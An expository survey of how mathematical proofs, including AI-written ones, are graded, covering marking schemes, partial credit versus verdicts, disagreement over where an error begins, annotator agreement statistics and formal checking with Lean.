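Ma and colleagues used the full scale from 0 to 7 for ProofBench, with a separate marking scheme for each of its 145 competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes from the problems and reference solutions. The instructions it received followed Chen's advice to list what earns points, what earns nothing and what loses points. At least 4 of the 7 points had to go to the main idea. The team's experts judged about 85% of the schemes reasonable and high quality.

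One of the schemes is for problem 2 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Let *P* be a polynomial of degree *n* with real coefficients, no repeated roots and *P*(0) ≠ 0, and let *k* be a whole number from 1 to *n* − 1. Suppose that every polynomial of degree *k* that divides *P* has at least one zero coefficient. The task is to prove that *P* has a non-real root.

The reference solution supposes that all the roots are real and derives a contradiction in four stages.

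- **Reduction, 1 point.** It is enough to treat *n* = *k* + 1, because any *k* + 1 of the roots give a smaller polynomial with the same property. Write *P*(*x*) = (*x* + *r*₁)(*x* + *r*₂)…(*x* + *r*ₙ).
- **Shared zero, 2 points.** Leaving out one factor at a time gives *n* polynomials of degree *k*, each with a zero coefficient. The first and last coefficients are not zero, so only *n* − 2 positions remain. Two of the *n* polynomials must therefore have a zero in the same position.
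- **Neighboring zeros, 2 points.** Say these two polynomials leave out *x* + *r*₁ and *x* + *r*₂, and both have a zero at *x*ᵐ. Let *Q* be the product of the other factors, with coefficients *b*₀, *b*₁ and so on. Then *r*₂*b*ₘ + *b*ₘ₋₁ = 0 and *r*₁*b*ₘ + *b*ₘ₋₁ = 0. Since *r*₁ and *r*₂ differ, *b*ₘ and *b*ₘ₋₁ are both zero.
- **Lemma, 2 points, or 1 for a partial proof.** A polynomial with two neighboring zero coefficients cannot have roots that are all real and distinct. But the roots of *Q* are real and distinct, which is the contradiction.

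The points add up to 7 (1 + 2 + 2 + 2). The scheme caps the score at 6 if the proof does not justify the reduction, at 5 if the proof of the lemma is flawed, and at 3 if the argument stops after the shared zero. It deducts 1 point for a minor gap, such as never using the fact that *r*₁ and *r*₂ differ. Merely stating a theorem or working through specific examples earns no points.

The cap at 3 doesn't change the total, since the first two stages are worth 3 points together. The cap at 5 can lower the total. For example, a proof that completes the first three stages and earns 1 point for the lemma has 6 points, but it drops to 5 if the grader considers the partial proof flawed.

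A different valid proof can earn the same points. The scheme accepts two proofs of the lemma, one using Rolle's theorem on the zeros of derivatives and the other using Descartes' rule of signs. When a problem has several complete approaches, each gets its own list of points under Ma and colleagues' instructions. The grader uses only the list that gives the highest total and never adds points across lists.

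A marking scheme cannot list every approach to a proof, so Ma and colleagues told their experts to treat it as a reference, not a rigid checklist. They told machine graders to do this by matching each step of an unfamiliar proof to the scheme item that plays the same logical role, and by not penalizing the proof for omitting anything its method does not need.

The experts who reviewed the generated marking schemes complained that partial credit usually followed the official solution. For one USEMO problem, the generated schemes gave credit for steps of the official argument, while Chen's own scheme gave it according to how strong a bound the contestant had proved. A complete but unusual proof should get 7 under either approach, but a half-finished one could get nothing from a scheme tied to the official steps.

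Luong and colleagues describe an unfamiliar geometry proof whose key lemma was false as stated, because it left out the condition that a certain segment has a fixed slope. With that condition, the lemma follows at once. The human grader gave the proof 6 out of 7, but the team's machine grader marked the whole solution wrong.

### Adding points and taking them off

The USAMO scheme above mostly adds points for progress, but Chen explains that many competition schemes do not. Graders use the shorthand "2 + 2 = 7" for a two-part problem where either half earns 2 points and both together earn 7. If a scheme gives a few points for each of several useful first observations, a contestant who makes all of them often gets only the largest of those awards. A nearly complete solution may lose 1 point for omitting the easy first case of an induction, but proving only that case may earn nothing.

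Chen reproduces a marking scheme for USEMO 2021 problem 2 that shows how much the two methods can differ. The problem asks for every positive integer *n* such that 2ⁿ − 1 has exactly *n* positive divisors. For example, *n* = 6 works because 63 has the six divisors 1, 3, 7, 9, 21 and 63. Under the scheme, an incomplete solution gets its largest single award, and a complete solution gets 7 minus its largest deduction.

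Consider this flawed proof, which follows one of the two official solutions.

- Write *n* as a power of 2 times an odd number *m*, and factor 2ⁿ − 1 as (2ᵐ − 1)(2ᵐ + 1)(2²ᵐ + 1) and so on.
- Prove that one of the factors is a perfect square, because otherwise the number of divisors would contain one factor of 2 too many.
- State without proof that 2ʳ − 1 is a square only when *r* = 1, and 2ʳ + 1 only when *r* = 3.
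- Conclude that *m* is 1 or 3, and finish the problem correctly.

The third line is true but has no justification, so it is a gap, though an easy one to fill. If 2ʳ + 1 = *a*², then *a* − 1 and *a* + 1 are powers of 2 that differ by 2. They must be 2 and 4, so *r* is 3. If *r* is at least 2, then 2ʳ − 1 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, which no square does.

A grader who deducts points starts at 7 and takes off 1 for the gap, giving 6. A grader who counts only proven progress gives 2 points for showing that one factor is a square. This grader can't give the next award, 3 points for proving that *m* is 1 or 3, because that conclusion depends on the unproved line. Under the USEMO scheme, the proof gets 6 because it is otherwise correct. Whether a grader treats a solution as complete can therefore affect the mark more than any single item in the scheme.

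Adding points can also give a higher mark than the largest-award rule. Suppose a proof of the polynomial problem completes the first three stages but has no valid proof of the lemma. Adding the points gives 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. A grader who applied the largest-award rule to the same list would give 2.

That 5 is also the passing mark in the Open Proof Corpus, but the judges would probably reject the proof because it lacks the step that produces the contradiction, and that omission is more than a small slip. The USEMO proof would earn 6 points in competition, but judges might reject it for passing over a step that is not immediately obvious. A score is therefore hard to convert into a verdict without knowing how the grader arrived at it.

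### The dispute over partial credit

Ma and colleagues argue that a verdict does not record differences in quality. It groups an adequate proof worth 5 with an excellent one worth 7, which makes it harder to pick the best of several proofs. Luong and colleagues add that a solution may prove some of the steps of a full solution, and that the mark should reflect this. They also note that judging whether a claim has enough justification is partly subjective, and argue that such judgments matter less on a scale with more values. A doubtful gap that could reverse a verdict might lower a mark by only a point or two.

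Ma and colleagues see marking schemes as the way to keep these finer scores consistent. Some of their evidence comes from using OpenAI's o3 as a grader. Without a scheme or a reference solution, o3 scored weak proofs 1.7 points too high on average. When they gave it new schemes, written by the model that wrote the originals and from the same instructions, its average distance from the experts' marks rose from 0.96 to 1.16 points. This suggests that part of a score reflects the scheme and not the proof. It doesn't show that the new schemes were worse, because the experts had worked with the originals.

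The first argument for verdicts is that a proof, as written, either establishes its claim or does not, so a score of 5 does not turn an argument with a fatal error into a partial guarantee. Middle scores also require more judgment. Dekoninck and colleagues describe scoring proofs on a continuous scale as harder for machine judges than giving verdicts. Ma and colleagues required their human graders to agree exactly on which proofs deserved 0 or 7. For scores in between, graders had to agree on whether a proof showed partial progress (1 to 3) or was nearly complete (4 to 6), but small differences could remain until further discussion. The team attributes these differences to the ambiguity of informal proofs and to subjective judgment, which a marking scheme reduces but does not remove.

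Chen accepts partial credit but wants very little of it, so that a total score closely follows the number of problems solved. In one of Chen's examples, Alice and Bob each solve two problems, but Bob also gets generous partial marks on a third and scores 19 points to Alice's 14. The same can happen when researchers compare models. On ten problems, a model that solves three and gets nothing on the rest scores 21, while a model that solves none but earns 3 points on each scores 30.

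The main counterargument Chen gives to strict marking is that low scores may discourage students, which is not a reason to mark a language model generously. A better reason for generous marking is that pass-or-fail verdicts cannot distinguish between two models that both fail nearly every problem, even if one gets much further.

Another objection is that contestants learn to aim for partial credit. *Against exploitable rubrics* (vEnhance, 2024), a post on Chen's blog, calls a scheme exploitable if knowing it would encourage contestants to do something other than solve as many problems as possible. The post reports that IMO schemes have increasingly become additive, and cites a 2018 problem where contestants could earn a point just for ruling out an easy case. A coach who saw that item would have to tell students to look for similar points.

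The experts in Ma and colleagues' study found a related weakness in the schemes they reviewed. Many gave points for stating a lemma or formula without proving it or showing why it mattered. The experts considered this the most important problem to fix. It may be a greater problem with models than with students, because a model can easily list many relevant theorems.

In practice, verdicts and point schemes overlap. A verdict still depends on judging how serious a flaw is, since judges for the Open Proof Corpus must consider whether a proof would earn at least 5 points. A strict competition scheme is close to a verdict, with a point or two of adjustment at either end. The choice matters most for proofs in the middle, where a verdict discards the most information. Luong and colleagues report that the great majority of competition solutions score either 0 to 2 or 5 to 7, but rules such as "2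 + 2 = 7" help produce that pattern. A scheme that simply adds points may leave more proofs in the middle.

### Error locations beside the mark

Some of these protocols already collect part of what a step labeler would record.

| Source | Whole-proof mark | Other judgments | Error locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues | Correct or incorrect | Written justification | Optional highlighted sentences |
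| INSAIT | 6 or 7, or 0 or 1 | Written feedback | Optional notes on selected passages |
| Ma and colleagues | 0 to 7 | None required | Not required |
| Luong and colleagues | 7, 6, 1 or 0, though experts may use any whole number from 0 to 7 | None required | Not required |
| *QEDBENCH* | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1 | Written justification | Marked-up solution |
| Schmitt and colleagues | 0 to 3 | Four kinds of error and four achievements | Not required |

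Only *QEDBENCH* makes error locations a regular part of the mark. INSAIT tells judges to add notes only when they are useful and easy to create, so a passage without a note may still contain an error. Schmitt and colleagues' categories can show that a proof contains a calculation error, but not where it is.

Dekoninck and colleagues asked judges to highlight the parts of a proof relevant to their decision, so a highlighted sentence does not necessarily mark the first error. A judge who rejects a proof for a false lemma near the end has no need to highlight a harmless slip near the beginning, but a step labeler who counts every error would mark that slip as the first.

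## Why graders disagree about where an error begins

Two graders can read a proof carefully, agree that it fails, and still point to different steps. One example is the six-step proof that *n*³ − *n* is divisible by 24 for every odd positive integer *n*. The author writes *n* as 2*k* + 1 with *k* at least 1 (step 0) and factors *n*³ − *n* as 4*k*(*k* + 1)(2*k* + 1) (step 1). The author then writes that it is enough to show that "this number" is divisible by 4 and by 6 (step 2), proves both (steps 3 and 4), using the sum of the first *k* squares for 6, and concludes that the number is divisible by 24 (step 5).

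### Three answers for one proof

Step 0 is false as written. It leaves out *n* = 1, so the rest of the proof covers only odd numbers from 3 upward. A grader who reads from the top and stops at the first false statement will place the error at step 0. The argument against placing it there is that one line (1³ − 1 = 0) repairs step 0 but does not fix the more serious problem.

One can argue that the error begins at step 2, where the strategy goes wrong. The rule behind it fails for the number 12, so steps 3 and 4, though true, carry out a plan that can't work.

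There is also a good, though less obvious, case that the first invalid inference is in step 5. Step 2 is about "this number", *n*³ − *n*, which is divisible by 24 whenever *n* is odd. In standard logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever B is true, so step 2 is literally true, and only the general rule that a reader infers from it is false. Step 2 also doesn't affect the proof until step 5 relies on it. If the last line had combined steps 1 and 4 to get 24 times a sum of squares, the proof would have been correct apart from *n* = 1, and step 2 would have been an unused plan.

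All three graders would give the verdict "invalid", but they would place the first error at step indexes 0, 2 and 5. No two of them would agree on the location, even if neighboring steps counted as a match.

### What the graders disagree about

The choice between steps 2 and 5 depends on whether an error begins when the author announces a false idea or uses it, and on how graders treat inherited errors. A grader who takes earlier steps as given and judges each new step on its own logic will pass step 5, because it relies on step 2's claim that 4 and 6 are enough. That grader must mark step 2 or miss the flaw. A grader who considers step 2 a mere plan, with nothing asserted, must mark step 5 to avoid missing it. Instructions about inherited errors don't determine which step to mark unless they also specify whether a plan counts as an assertion.

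Graders can also disagree when a solution carries an early error forward and then makes a new one. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had annotators find the first false step in physics solutions rather than proofs. In one of their training examples, step 2 gives a body's release height as 2*R* instead of the *R* stated in the problem, and the solution then uses 2*R* consistently. Step 7 contains a separate mistake that determines the numerical answer. Their rule selects step 2, the earliest false statement, so that annotators need not decide which mistake caused the wrong answer. A grader who wanted to explain the wrong answer would choose step 7.

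Graders who choose between steps 0 and 2 disagree about how serious an error must be to count. If a protocol records only one step index, they have to pick one. The protocol of Kong and colleagues avoids part of this problem because it has separate fields for recoverable errors and the first fatal error, so an annotator could record step 0 as recoverable and step 2 as fatal.

Annotators can also disagree when an author corrects a mistake. Suppose the author had followed step 2 by noting that 12 is a counterexample, and had then finished the proof correctly from steps 1 and 4. Under the rules of Yeadon and colleagues, an author may propose an approach, test it and drop it without error, but a false statement made along the way counts as an error even if the author later corrects it. So step 2 could still be the first error if annotators read it as a statement of the false rule, while someone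 judging the finished argument might find nothing wrong with it. In the discussion after a pilot study, exploratory reasoning of this kind was the largest source of disagreement among the annotators.

How a proof is divided into steps affects how much of this disagreement appears in the data. If steps 0 to 2 were merged into one step, the graders who chose 0 and 2 would give the same index while still disagreeing about where the error begins. Agreement rates are therefore hard to compare between datasets with steps of different sizes.

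### When a gap counts as an error

Step 4 uses the formula for the sum of the first *k* squares without proving it. Most graders would accept this because the formula is standard. But a missing justification can be the earliest defect in a proof, and protocols differ on whether it counts as an error.

Kong and colleagues instruct their verifier to report the earliest step with a mathematical error or an unjustified leap. Yeadon and colleagues count an omitted derivation or an unsupported but plausible claim as an error only if it is demonstrably false. If a proof relies on a true but unproved lemma in step 3 and makes a false statement in step 6, the error begins at step 3 under the first rule and at step 6 under the second, even if the graders agree about every line.

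Philosophers of mathematics have tried to define a gap in a proof, partly because mathematicians often describe a rigorous proof as one without gaps. Hamami's *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference* examines three definitions based on formal derivations, which spell out every inference using fixed logical rules.

- An inference has a gap if nobody has written out its formal derivation. This definition is too strict, since it finds gaps in nearly every ordinary proof.
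- An inference has a gap if no formal derivation of it is possible. This is too lenient. Researchers have formally proved the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among large numbers. A "proof" that jumped from the axioms straight to this theorem would therefore have no gap.
- An inference has a gap if nobody could routinely produce a formal derivation. This is closer to what many mathematicians have in mind, but "routinely" has no precise meaning, and people who formalize proofs rarely find the work routine.

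Hamami prefers the logician Dag Prawitz's account, in which an inference is valid if it consists of an operation that turns justifications for the premises into a justification for the conclusion. Under this account, step 5 is invalid even with a true conclusion, because passing from 4 and 6 to 24 does not justify anything. The account also allows different mathematical communities to have different standards. This fits the history of mathematics, but it means that two graders with different training may disagree about the same gap and both be right.

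Some gaps in proofs are deliberate. Fallis (2003), in *Intentional gaps in mathematical proofs*, distinguishes three kinds of gap, including the enthymematic gap, where the author has the missing steps in mind but does not write them down. For *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs*, Andersen (2020) interviewed mathematicians about how they referee papers and found that their refereeing limits the number of certain intentional gaps in published proofs.

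A referee can ask for a missing step, but a grader with only a model's written proof can't tell whether the model could have supplied it. The judges for the Open Proof Corpus had to assume that it could not. An omission that is acceptable in a journal may therefore be an error in a model's proof, and a mathematician who grades as they would referee will probably mark fewer gaps than the instructions require.

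Machine graders can also disagree with experts about what counts as an error. When Kong and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, it rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. For example, it treated a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a substantive error.

### How often experts choose the same step

In 2024, Zheng and colleagues published a table showing how many experts, up to five, were needed for three to choose the same first-error index. The table covers only the solutions the team kept.

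| Problems | Solutions | First three agreed | Needed a fourth | Needed a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | Flawed | 66.7% | 21.3% | 12.1% |
| GSM8K | Correct | 95.9% | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| MATH (competition) | Flawed | 59.4% | 24.4% | 16.2% |
| MATH | Correct | 91.9% | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| OlympiadBench | Flawed | 52.8% | 24.1% | 23.1% |
| OlympiadBench | Correct | 85.0% | 9.1% | 5.9% |
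| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | Flawed | 47.8% | 25.6% | 26.6% |
| Omni-MATH | Correct | 80.1% | 13.7% | 6.2% |

Experts agree less as the problems get harder, and they always agree less on flawed solutions than on correct ones. The task accounts for part of this gap because experts who accept a solution all give the same answer, −1, while those who reject a nine-step solution can still disagree about which of the nine steps the error begins in.

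Solution length may explain some of the effect of difficulty, since flawed solutions average 5.3 steps for GSM8K and 8.6 for Omni-MATH. Length can't explain the whole effect, because experts agreed more often on flawed OlympiadBench solutions than on flawed Omni-MATH ones, even though the OlympiadBench solutions are slightly longer, at 8.9 steps.

The published percentages do not separate experts who chose a different step from experts who found no error. They also leave out the solutions that the team discarded, about 30% of the total, nearly all because no three of five experts agreed.

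Five experts can fail to reach a majority only if they give at least three different answers, because with two answers, one would have at least three votes. So nearly 30% of the solutions drew three or more different answers from five people with doctoral-level training. For example, votes of 0, 0, 2, 2 and 5 would have removed the proof about *n*³ − *n* from the collection.

### A simple model of the annotators

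One explanation for these figures is that every solution is about equally hard to label and that experts sometimes miss the right answer. A small model can test this. Suppose each flawed solution has one main location for its first error. Each expert independently finds it with probability *p* = 1 − *q*, and experts who miss it never choose the same alternative. Three experts can then agree only on the main location, with these probabilities:

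- All of the first three find it: *p*³.
- Two of the first three find it, and so does the fourth: 3*p*³*q*.
- Two of the first four find it, and so does the fifth: 6*p*³*q*².

The team keeps a solution with probability *p*³(1 + 3*q* + 6*q*²). Among the solutions it keeps, the share on which the first three experts agree is 1 / (1 + 3*q* + 6*q*²).

For flawed Omni-MATH solutions that share is 0.478, which gives a *q* of about 0.24. If experts missed the main location that often, the team would discard about 10% of these solutions. The same calculation for every row of the table, with −1 as the main answer for correct solutions, gives an overall discard rate of about 4%, while the reported rate is about 30%.

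A second test is how many experts each solution needed. If *q* were 0.24 for every solution, the fourth expert would have settled 35% of the retained flawed Omni-MATH solutions and the fifth 17%. The actual shares are 25.6% and 26.6%. The fifth expert settled more solutions than predicted, which suggests that *q* varies between solutions.

A version with two groups of solutions fits better. Experts always agree on the first group, and each expert misses the main location in the second group with probability *q*. For flawed Omni-MATH solutions, fitting this version to the table puts 17% of the original solutions in the first group and gives a *q* of about 0.52.

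| | Reported | One group | Two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH, flawed: first three agreed | 47.8% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| Omni-MATH, flawed: needed a fourth | 25.6% | 35% | 25.6% |
| Omni-MATH, flawed: needed a fifth | 26.6% | 17% | 26.6% |
| All solutions: discarded | About 30% | 4% | 25% |

The two-group version has two adjustable numbers for each row of the agreement table, so it automatically matches the first three lines here. The discard rate is a better test because it was not used in the fitting.

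Neither version describes real annotators well. Misses can coincide, since several experts could choose each of steps 0, 2 and 5 in the example. For a given *q*, this would make three experts more likely to agree and so reduce discards, but they could agree on an answer that most others would reject. The experts were probably not equally skilled, and they all saw the same reference solutions, so their answers were not fully independent. Real solutions also don't fall into just two groups, and the 17% would change with other assumptions about the first group.

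The evidence against the one-group version is much stronger than the evidence for any particular alternative. Disagreement is concentrated in some solutions, and the published collection does not include those with the most disagreement.

### Whether there is an error at all

Some disagreements about the first error are about whether the solution contains an error at all. Uesato and colleagues measured this kind of disagreement in 2022, using solutions to grade-school problems by models that are now obsolete. For each model, two raters checked solutions to 200 problems, and every solution had a correct final answer. The team reported the trace error rate, which is the share of these solutions with at least one wrong step, averaged over the two raters. They also reported a range. The low end counts a solution as flawed only if both raters found an error, and the high end counts it if either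 did.

One model had an average trace error rate of 19.8%. Both raters rejected 7.9% of its solutions, and at least one rater rejected 31.7%. They therefore disagreed about 23.8% of the solutions, and only a quarter of the solutions rejected by either rater were rejected by both. For the model with the lowest average rate, 3.4%, at least one rater rejected 6.8% of the solutions, but the two raters never rejected the same solution.

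With ranges this wide, a ranking can reverse. One system scored 12.4% (2.1% to 22.8%) and another 11.4% (4.8% to 18.0%). The first system is better if both raters must agree and worse if one rater is enough.

In the same project, raters agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time for the solutions used in training, with a kappa of 0.915. This agreement is slightly inflated, because the team had already removed raters who often disagreed with others. For the solutions with correct answers, raters agreed 87% of the time on whether there was any error, but kappa was only 0.34.

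Uesato and colleagues attribute the difference to the final answers. The training solutions came from problems that the model usually got wrong, and a solution with a wrong answer often contains a fairly clear mistake. When the answer is right, a faulty step can be much harder to identify. A proof of a stated claim is more like a solution with a right answer, so high agreement on solutions with wrong answers is a poor guide to agreement on proofs.

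### Newer data on full proofs

Few published datasets include step labels from two people working independently on the same full proofs. The closest match is an audit in *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2026). It used 300 university-level textbook problems, 227 of which ask for a proof, with answers mainly from versions of a 30-billion-parameter open model. One expert labeled 600 of the answers, and a second relabeled 180 of those without seeing the first expert's labels.

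Both graders worked from the same numbered steps and the same reference solution. They were told to ignore harmless flaws in style and notation and to record only the first substantive error. These conditions should have removed several causes of disagreement in the proof about *n*³ − *n*.

The experts agreed on whether to accept an answer in 89.4% of cases, with a kappa of 0.771. When both rejected an answer, they chose the same step in 52.8% of cases (95% interval, 43.2% to 62.1%) and the same or adjacent steps in 76.9%. About a quarter of the pairs were therefore one step apart, which could be because an idea was announced in one step and used in the next. Almost another quarter were at least two steps apart, which can be a lot of text in this dataset because a step is a whole paragraph if the model did not number its steps.

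The pilot study by Yeadon and colleagues produced similar figures for physics. Six annotators each labeled 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 85.9% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, 43.4% on the exact step, and 64.3% to within one step.

The main study compared labels from physicists with labels from a debate between two AI models. When both sources named a step, the step was the same in 51.4% of cases. Uniform guessing would have produced 15.1% agreement, so the labels contain information about where errors occur. But the samples are small and come from two subjects, so it is too early to treat a figure near 50% as typical.

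Teams also differ in how they turn conflicting answers into one label. Zheng and colleagues required three matching votes. On Yeadon's team, the lead author resolved disagreements without seeing which source had proposed each label, and set 42 of 237 labels this way, including 16 of the 24 for solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning. Fang and colleagues used an automatic verifier that reviews each answer eight times and records the earliest step that any review rejects. If seven reviews of the *n*³ − *n* proof returned 2 and one returned 0, the verifier would record 0, while a rule requiring three matching votes would give 2.

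### What a formal proof checker can settle

Lean gives the same result every time it checks a given formal proof, but someone must first translate the informal step into a formal statement. Each disputed step of the example has more than one reasonable translation, so Lean alone may not end these disputes.

| Step | Possible translation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every odd positive *n* equals 2*k* + 1 for some *k* of at least 1 | False for *n* = 1 |
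| 0 | Assume that *n* = 2*k* + 1 and that *k* is at least 1 | Nothing to prove yet |
| 2 | Every number divisible by 4 and by 6 is divisible by 24 | False for 12 |
| 2 | If *n* is odd and *n*³ − *n* is divisible by 4 and by 6, it is divisible by 24 | True |
| 5 | From steps 3 and 4 alone, any such number is divisible by 24 | False for 12 |
| 5 | From steps 1 and 4, *n*³ − *n* is divisible by 24 | True |

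With the second translation each time, Lean would accept the argument for every odd number from 3 upward, leaving only *n* = 1 unproved. The proof fails immediately with the first translation of step 0. Lean can check whether each of these formal statements is true, but it can't determine which of them the author meant.

*FaithSieve* describes two ways such a check can go wrong. The first is a locality mismatch. If a proof goes from *a* to *b* and then from *b* to *c*, a formal proof that *a* implies *c* does not show that either inference was sound. The true translation of step 5 has this problem, because it takes a valid route the author did not take. The second is a semantic mismatch, where the formal statement drops an assumption, reverses an implication or otherwise changes the claim.

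To reduce the first problem, the system divides each step into smaller inferences and writes down what each one has to establish. To reduce the second, a language model compares each formal statement with the original and scores it from 0 to 1:

*S* = √(*P* × *C*) × *H*

Here *P* measures how well the formal statement preserves the premises, *C* the conclusion, and *H* the meaning as a whole, including the direction of the implication. A translation that keeps the conclusion perfectly (*C* = 1) but loses most of the premises (*P* = 0.25), with an *H* of 0.8, scores 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The system revises statements that score too low and uses a result from Lean only if the statement passes.

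The system tries to prove either the statement or its negation, depending on how suspicious the inference looks. If it runs out of time, it records the result as inconclusive, because failing to find a proof does not show that the step is false.

These precautions improved accuracy in tests on 350 algebra and number theory proofs. The full system, built on GPT-5.4, chose the same answer as the experts for 81.4% of the proofs, compared with 72.3% for GPT-5.4 alone. Accuracy fell to 70.9% when the researchers relaxed the check on meaning, and to 60.9% when they removed the division into smaller inferences. Both results are below that of GPT-5.4 alone, so formal evidence about the wrong statement can be worse than no formal evidence.

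The check on meaning still depends on a language model's reading of an informal sentence, so part of the original dispute remains. Lean also can't determine how large a gap an author may leave. If Lean proves a statement that the author asserted without proof, the statement is true, but the author may still have needed to justify it.

The full system gave the right verdict on 93.7% of the proofs, about 12 percentage points more than its accuracy on exact answers. The difference comes from 43 flawed proofs that it rejected while naming a different step from the experts. Because each proof has a single reference index, all 43 count as misses, even if some of the system's choices were as defensible as step 0 or step 5 in the proof about *n*³ − *n*.

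## How far graders disagree about a whole-proof mark

In the few studies that have measured this, two experts who both reject a proof choose the same faulty step only about half the time. Experts agree more often about the mark for the whole proof, but published agreement rates are hard to compare because the scales and graders differ so much.

### Agreement between human graders

Most of the available figures come from projects that had two people mark some of their AI-written proofs. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) covers student work instead, on a proof question in five linked parts from a computer science course at a US university. One graduate and one undergraduate teaching assistant independently marked each of 30 submissions, choosing a quality level for each part.

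| Study | Work marked more than once | Graders | Scale | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues | About 500 competition proofs | Judges with olympiad experience | Valid or invalid | 90.4% same verdict |
| Ma and colleagues | About 180 competition proofs | Three experts | 0 to 7 | 87.5% within one point |
| Schmitt and colleagues | Answers to 18 research questions (144 comparisons) | Mathematicians | 0 to 3 | 56.2% same score, 89.6% within one point |
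| Mahinpei and colleagues | 150 answers by students | Six teaching assistants | Levels in a marking scheme | 86.7% same level |

Every study has a figure near 90%, but agreement within one point is a much weaker test on a short scale. Two graders who picked scores at random, with every score equally likely, would be within one point of each other 63% of the time on a scale from 0 to 3 and 34% of the time on a scale from 0 to 7. Real graders don't use all scores equally, so these are only rough baselines.

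Working conditions also differed. Two of Ma and colleagues' experts first marked 108 proofs as a trial, settled their differences and passed on what they had learned. The experts then worked in shared meeting rooms, used the same marking schemes and could consult a model's assessment. These conditions should raise agreement, but some could do so without making the marks more accurate. For instance, both experts might accept the same mistaken assessment from the model.

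Schmitt and colleagues' graders agreed less. Their kappa of 0.40 implies that about 27% of their scores would have matched by chance. Agreement was at least 80% on nine questions, between 60% and 79% on eight, and below 60% on one. With only 18 questions, a few unusual ones could noticeably change the overall figure.

Dekoninck and colleagues use their 90.4% to estimate how often a single judge is wrong. If each judge errs with probability *p*, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

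(1 − *p*)² + *p*² = 0.904

This gives an error rate *p* of about 5% for each judge. The estimate is probably too low, because two judges may well miss the same subtle gap and agree on the wrong verdict. If 5% of the proofs contain an error that no judge notices, and judges err independently on the rest, two judges could still agree 90.4% of the time even though each is wrong about 10% of the time.

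Errors in the human verdicts also limit how well a machine grader can score. If 5% of the verdicts are wrong, a perfect grader would match only 95% of them. OpenAI's GPT-5 matched 90.8% in 2025, which Dekoninck and colleagues consider on a par with human judges. If 5% of the human verdicts are wrong and GPT-5's errors are independent of those errors, its true error rate is also about 5%. If GPT-5 tends to miss the errors that people miss, its true error rate is higher.

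### Missed errors

Two graders can give different marks because one of them missed an error, which is clearly a mistake. They can also differ without either being clearly wrong, because they disagree about how serious an error is or expect different amounts of justification. All three could happen with the proof that *n*³ − *n* is divisible by 24 for odd *n*. A tired grader might not notice the false rule that any number divisible by 4 and by 6 is divisible by 24, and give full marks. Of two graders who notice it, one might take off two points and the other might treat the proof as a failure. Another grader might object that the author never proved the formula for the sum of squares.

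Missed errors seem to cause most disagreements about verdicts. The coordinator of the Open Proof Corpus reviewed the conflicting verdicts and traced most of them to errors that one judge had overlooked. Clearer instructions could not have prevented these oversights. The judges often didn't realize that their verdicts were uncertain. They flagged fewer than 3% of all proofs as uncertain, but disagreed on nearly 10% of the proofs that two judges marked. Mahinpei and colleagues likewise found that disagreements between teaching assistants often arose because one had missed an error.

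A grader can also see an error where there is none. When Schmitt and colleagues examined disagreements between graders, they found that the second grader sometimes rejected an answer because they did not know that a result it cited exists and applies. The question's author, who gives the official mark, is less likely to make this mistake, so the agreement rate may understate how reliable the official marks are. A second opinion from outside the exact field may also be less useful than it seems.

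Agreement on the eight yes-or-no questions about achievements and errors varied widely. These figures leave out "not sure" and "not applicable".

| Achievement | Agreement | Error | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the correct result | 93.7% | Invented results | 74.4% |
| Understood the problem | 81.5% | Misunderstood a concept | 74.0% |
| Made useful progress | 75.9% | Calculated wrongly | 70.4% |
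| Found a key insight | 68.9% | Used faulty logic | 66.7% |

Schmitt and colleagues attribute the low figures to subjective judgment. That is plausible for insight, but whether a calculation is wrong should be a matter of fact. Some graders probably missed calculation errors, or stopped looking after finding a more serious problem. The figures for errors are also less impressive than they look, since two graders who each ticked a box for a random half of the answers would agree 50% of the time.

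### How serious an error is

Mahinpei and colleagues also had o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from early 2025, mark the 30 submissions. Two copies marked each part, and a third chose the better response. The model is now old, so the size of the gap matters less than the reasons for it.

| Part | Two assistants | Graduate assistant and model | Undergraduate assistant and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96.7% | 100% | 96.7% |
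| B | 100% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| C | 73.3% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| D | 70.0% | 66.7% | 46.7% |
| E | 93.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| All parts | 86.7% | 67.3% | 62.7% |

In part E the two assistants almost always agreed with each other, and each disagreed with the model on 20 of 30 submissions, so random slips by the assistants can't explain the disagreement. The model often found real mistakes but chose a lower level for them than the assistants did, and the marking scheme left room for judgment about whether an error was major or minor. Later parts also depended on earlier ones, so graders had to decide how much to forgive when a student built on an earlier mistake, and the assistants tended to forgive more than the model did.

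Stronger models can be too generous as well as too harsh. ProofGrader, Ma and colleagues' machine grader, takes the median of five marks by OpenAI's o3, which is given a reference solution and a marking scheme. The team inspected 50 proofs on which at least two of the five marks differed from the experts' score by at least two points. ProofGrader often treated fatal errors, such as an invalid reduction to a simpler case, as minor problems of justification. It also rewarded proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated techniques, even when a central claim was false. When it was too harsh, it usually penalized an early misstep in an otherwise correct proof, deducted points twice for one flaw, or required justification for very small steps.

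A judge can find an error in a proof and still give it the wrong mark. In some of the tests in *QEDBENCH*, machine judges wrote a critique as well as a score. They frequently described a substantial flaw but still gave the proof a passing or overly generous score.

In *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs* (2016), Moore had four professors mark the same student proofs. Their scores for some proofs differed widely, partly because they disagreed about how serious the errors were.

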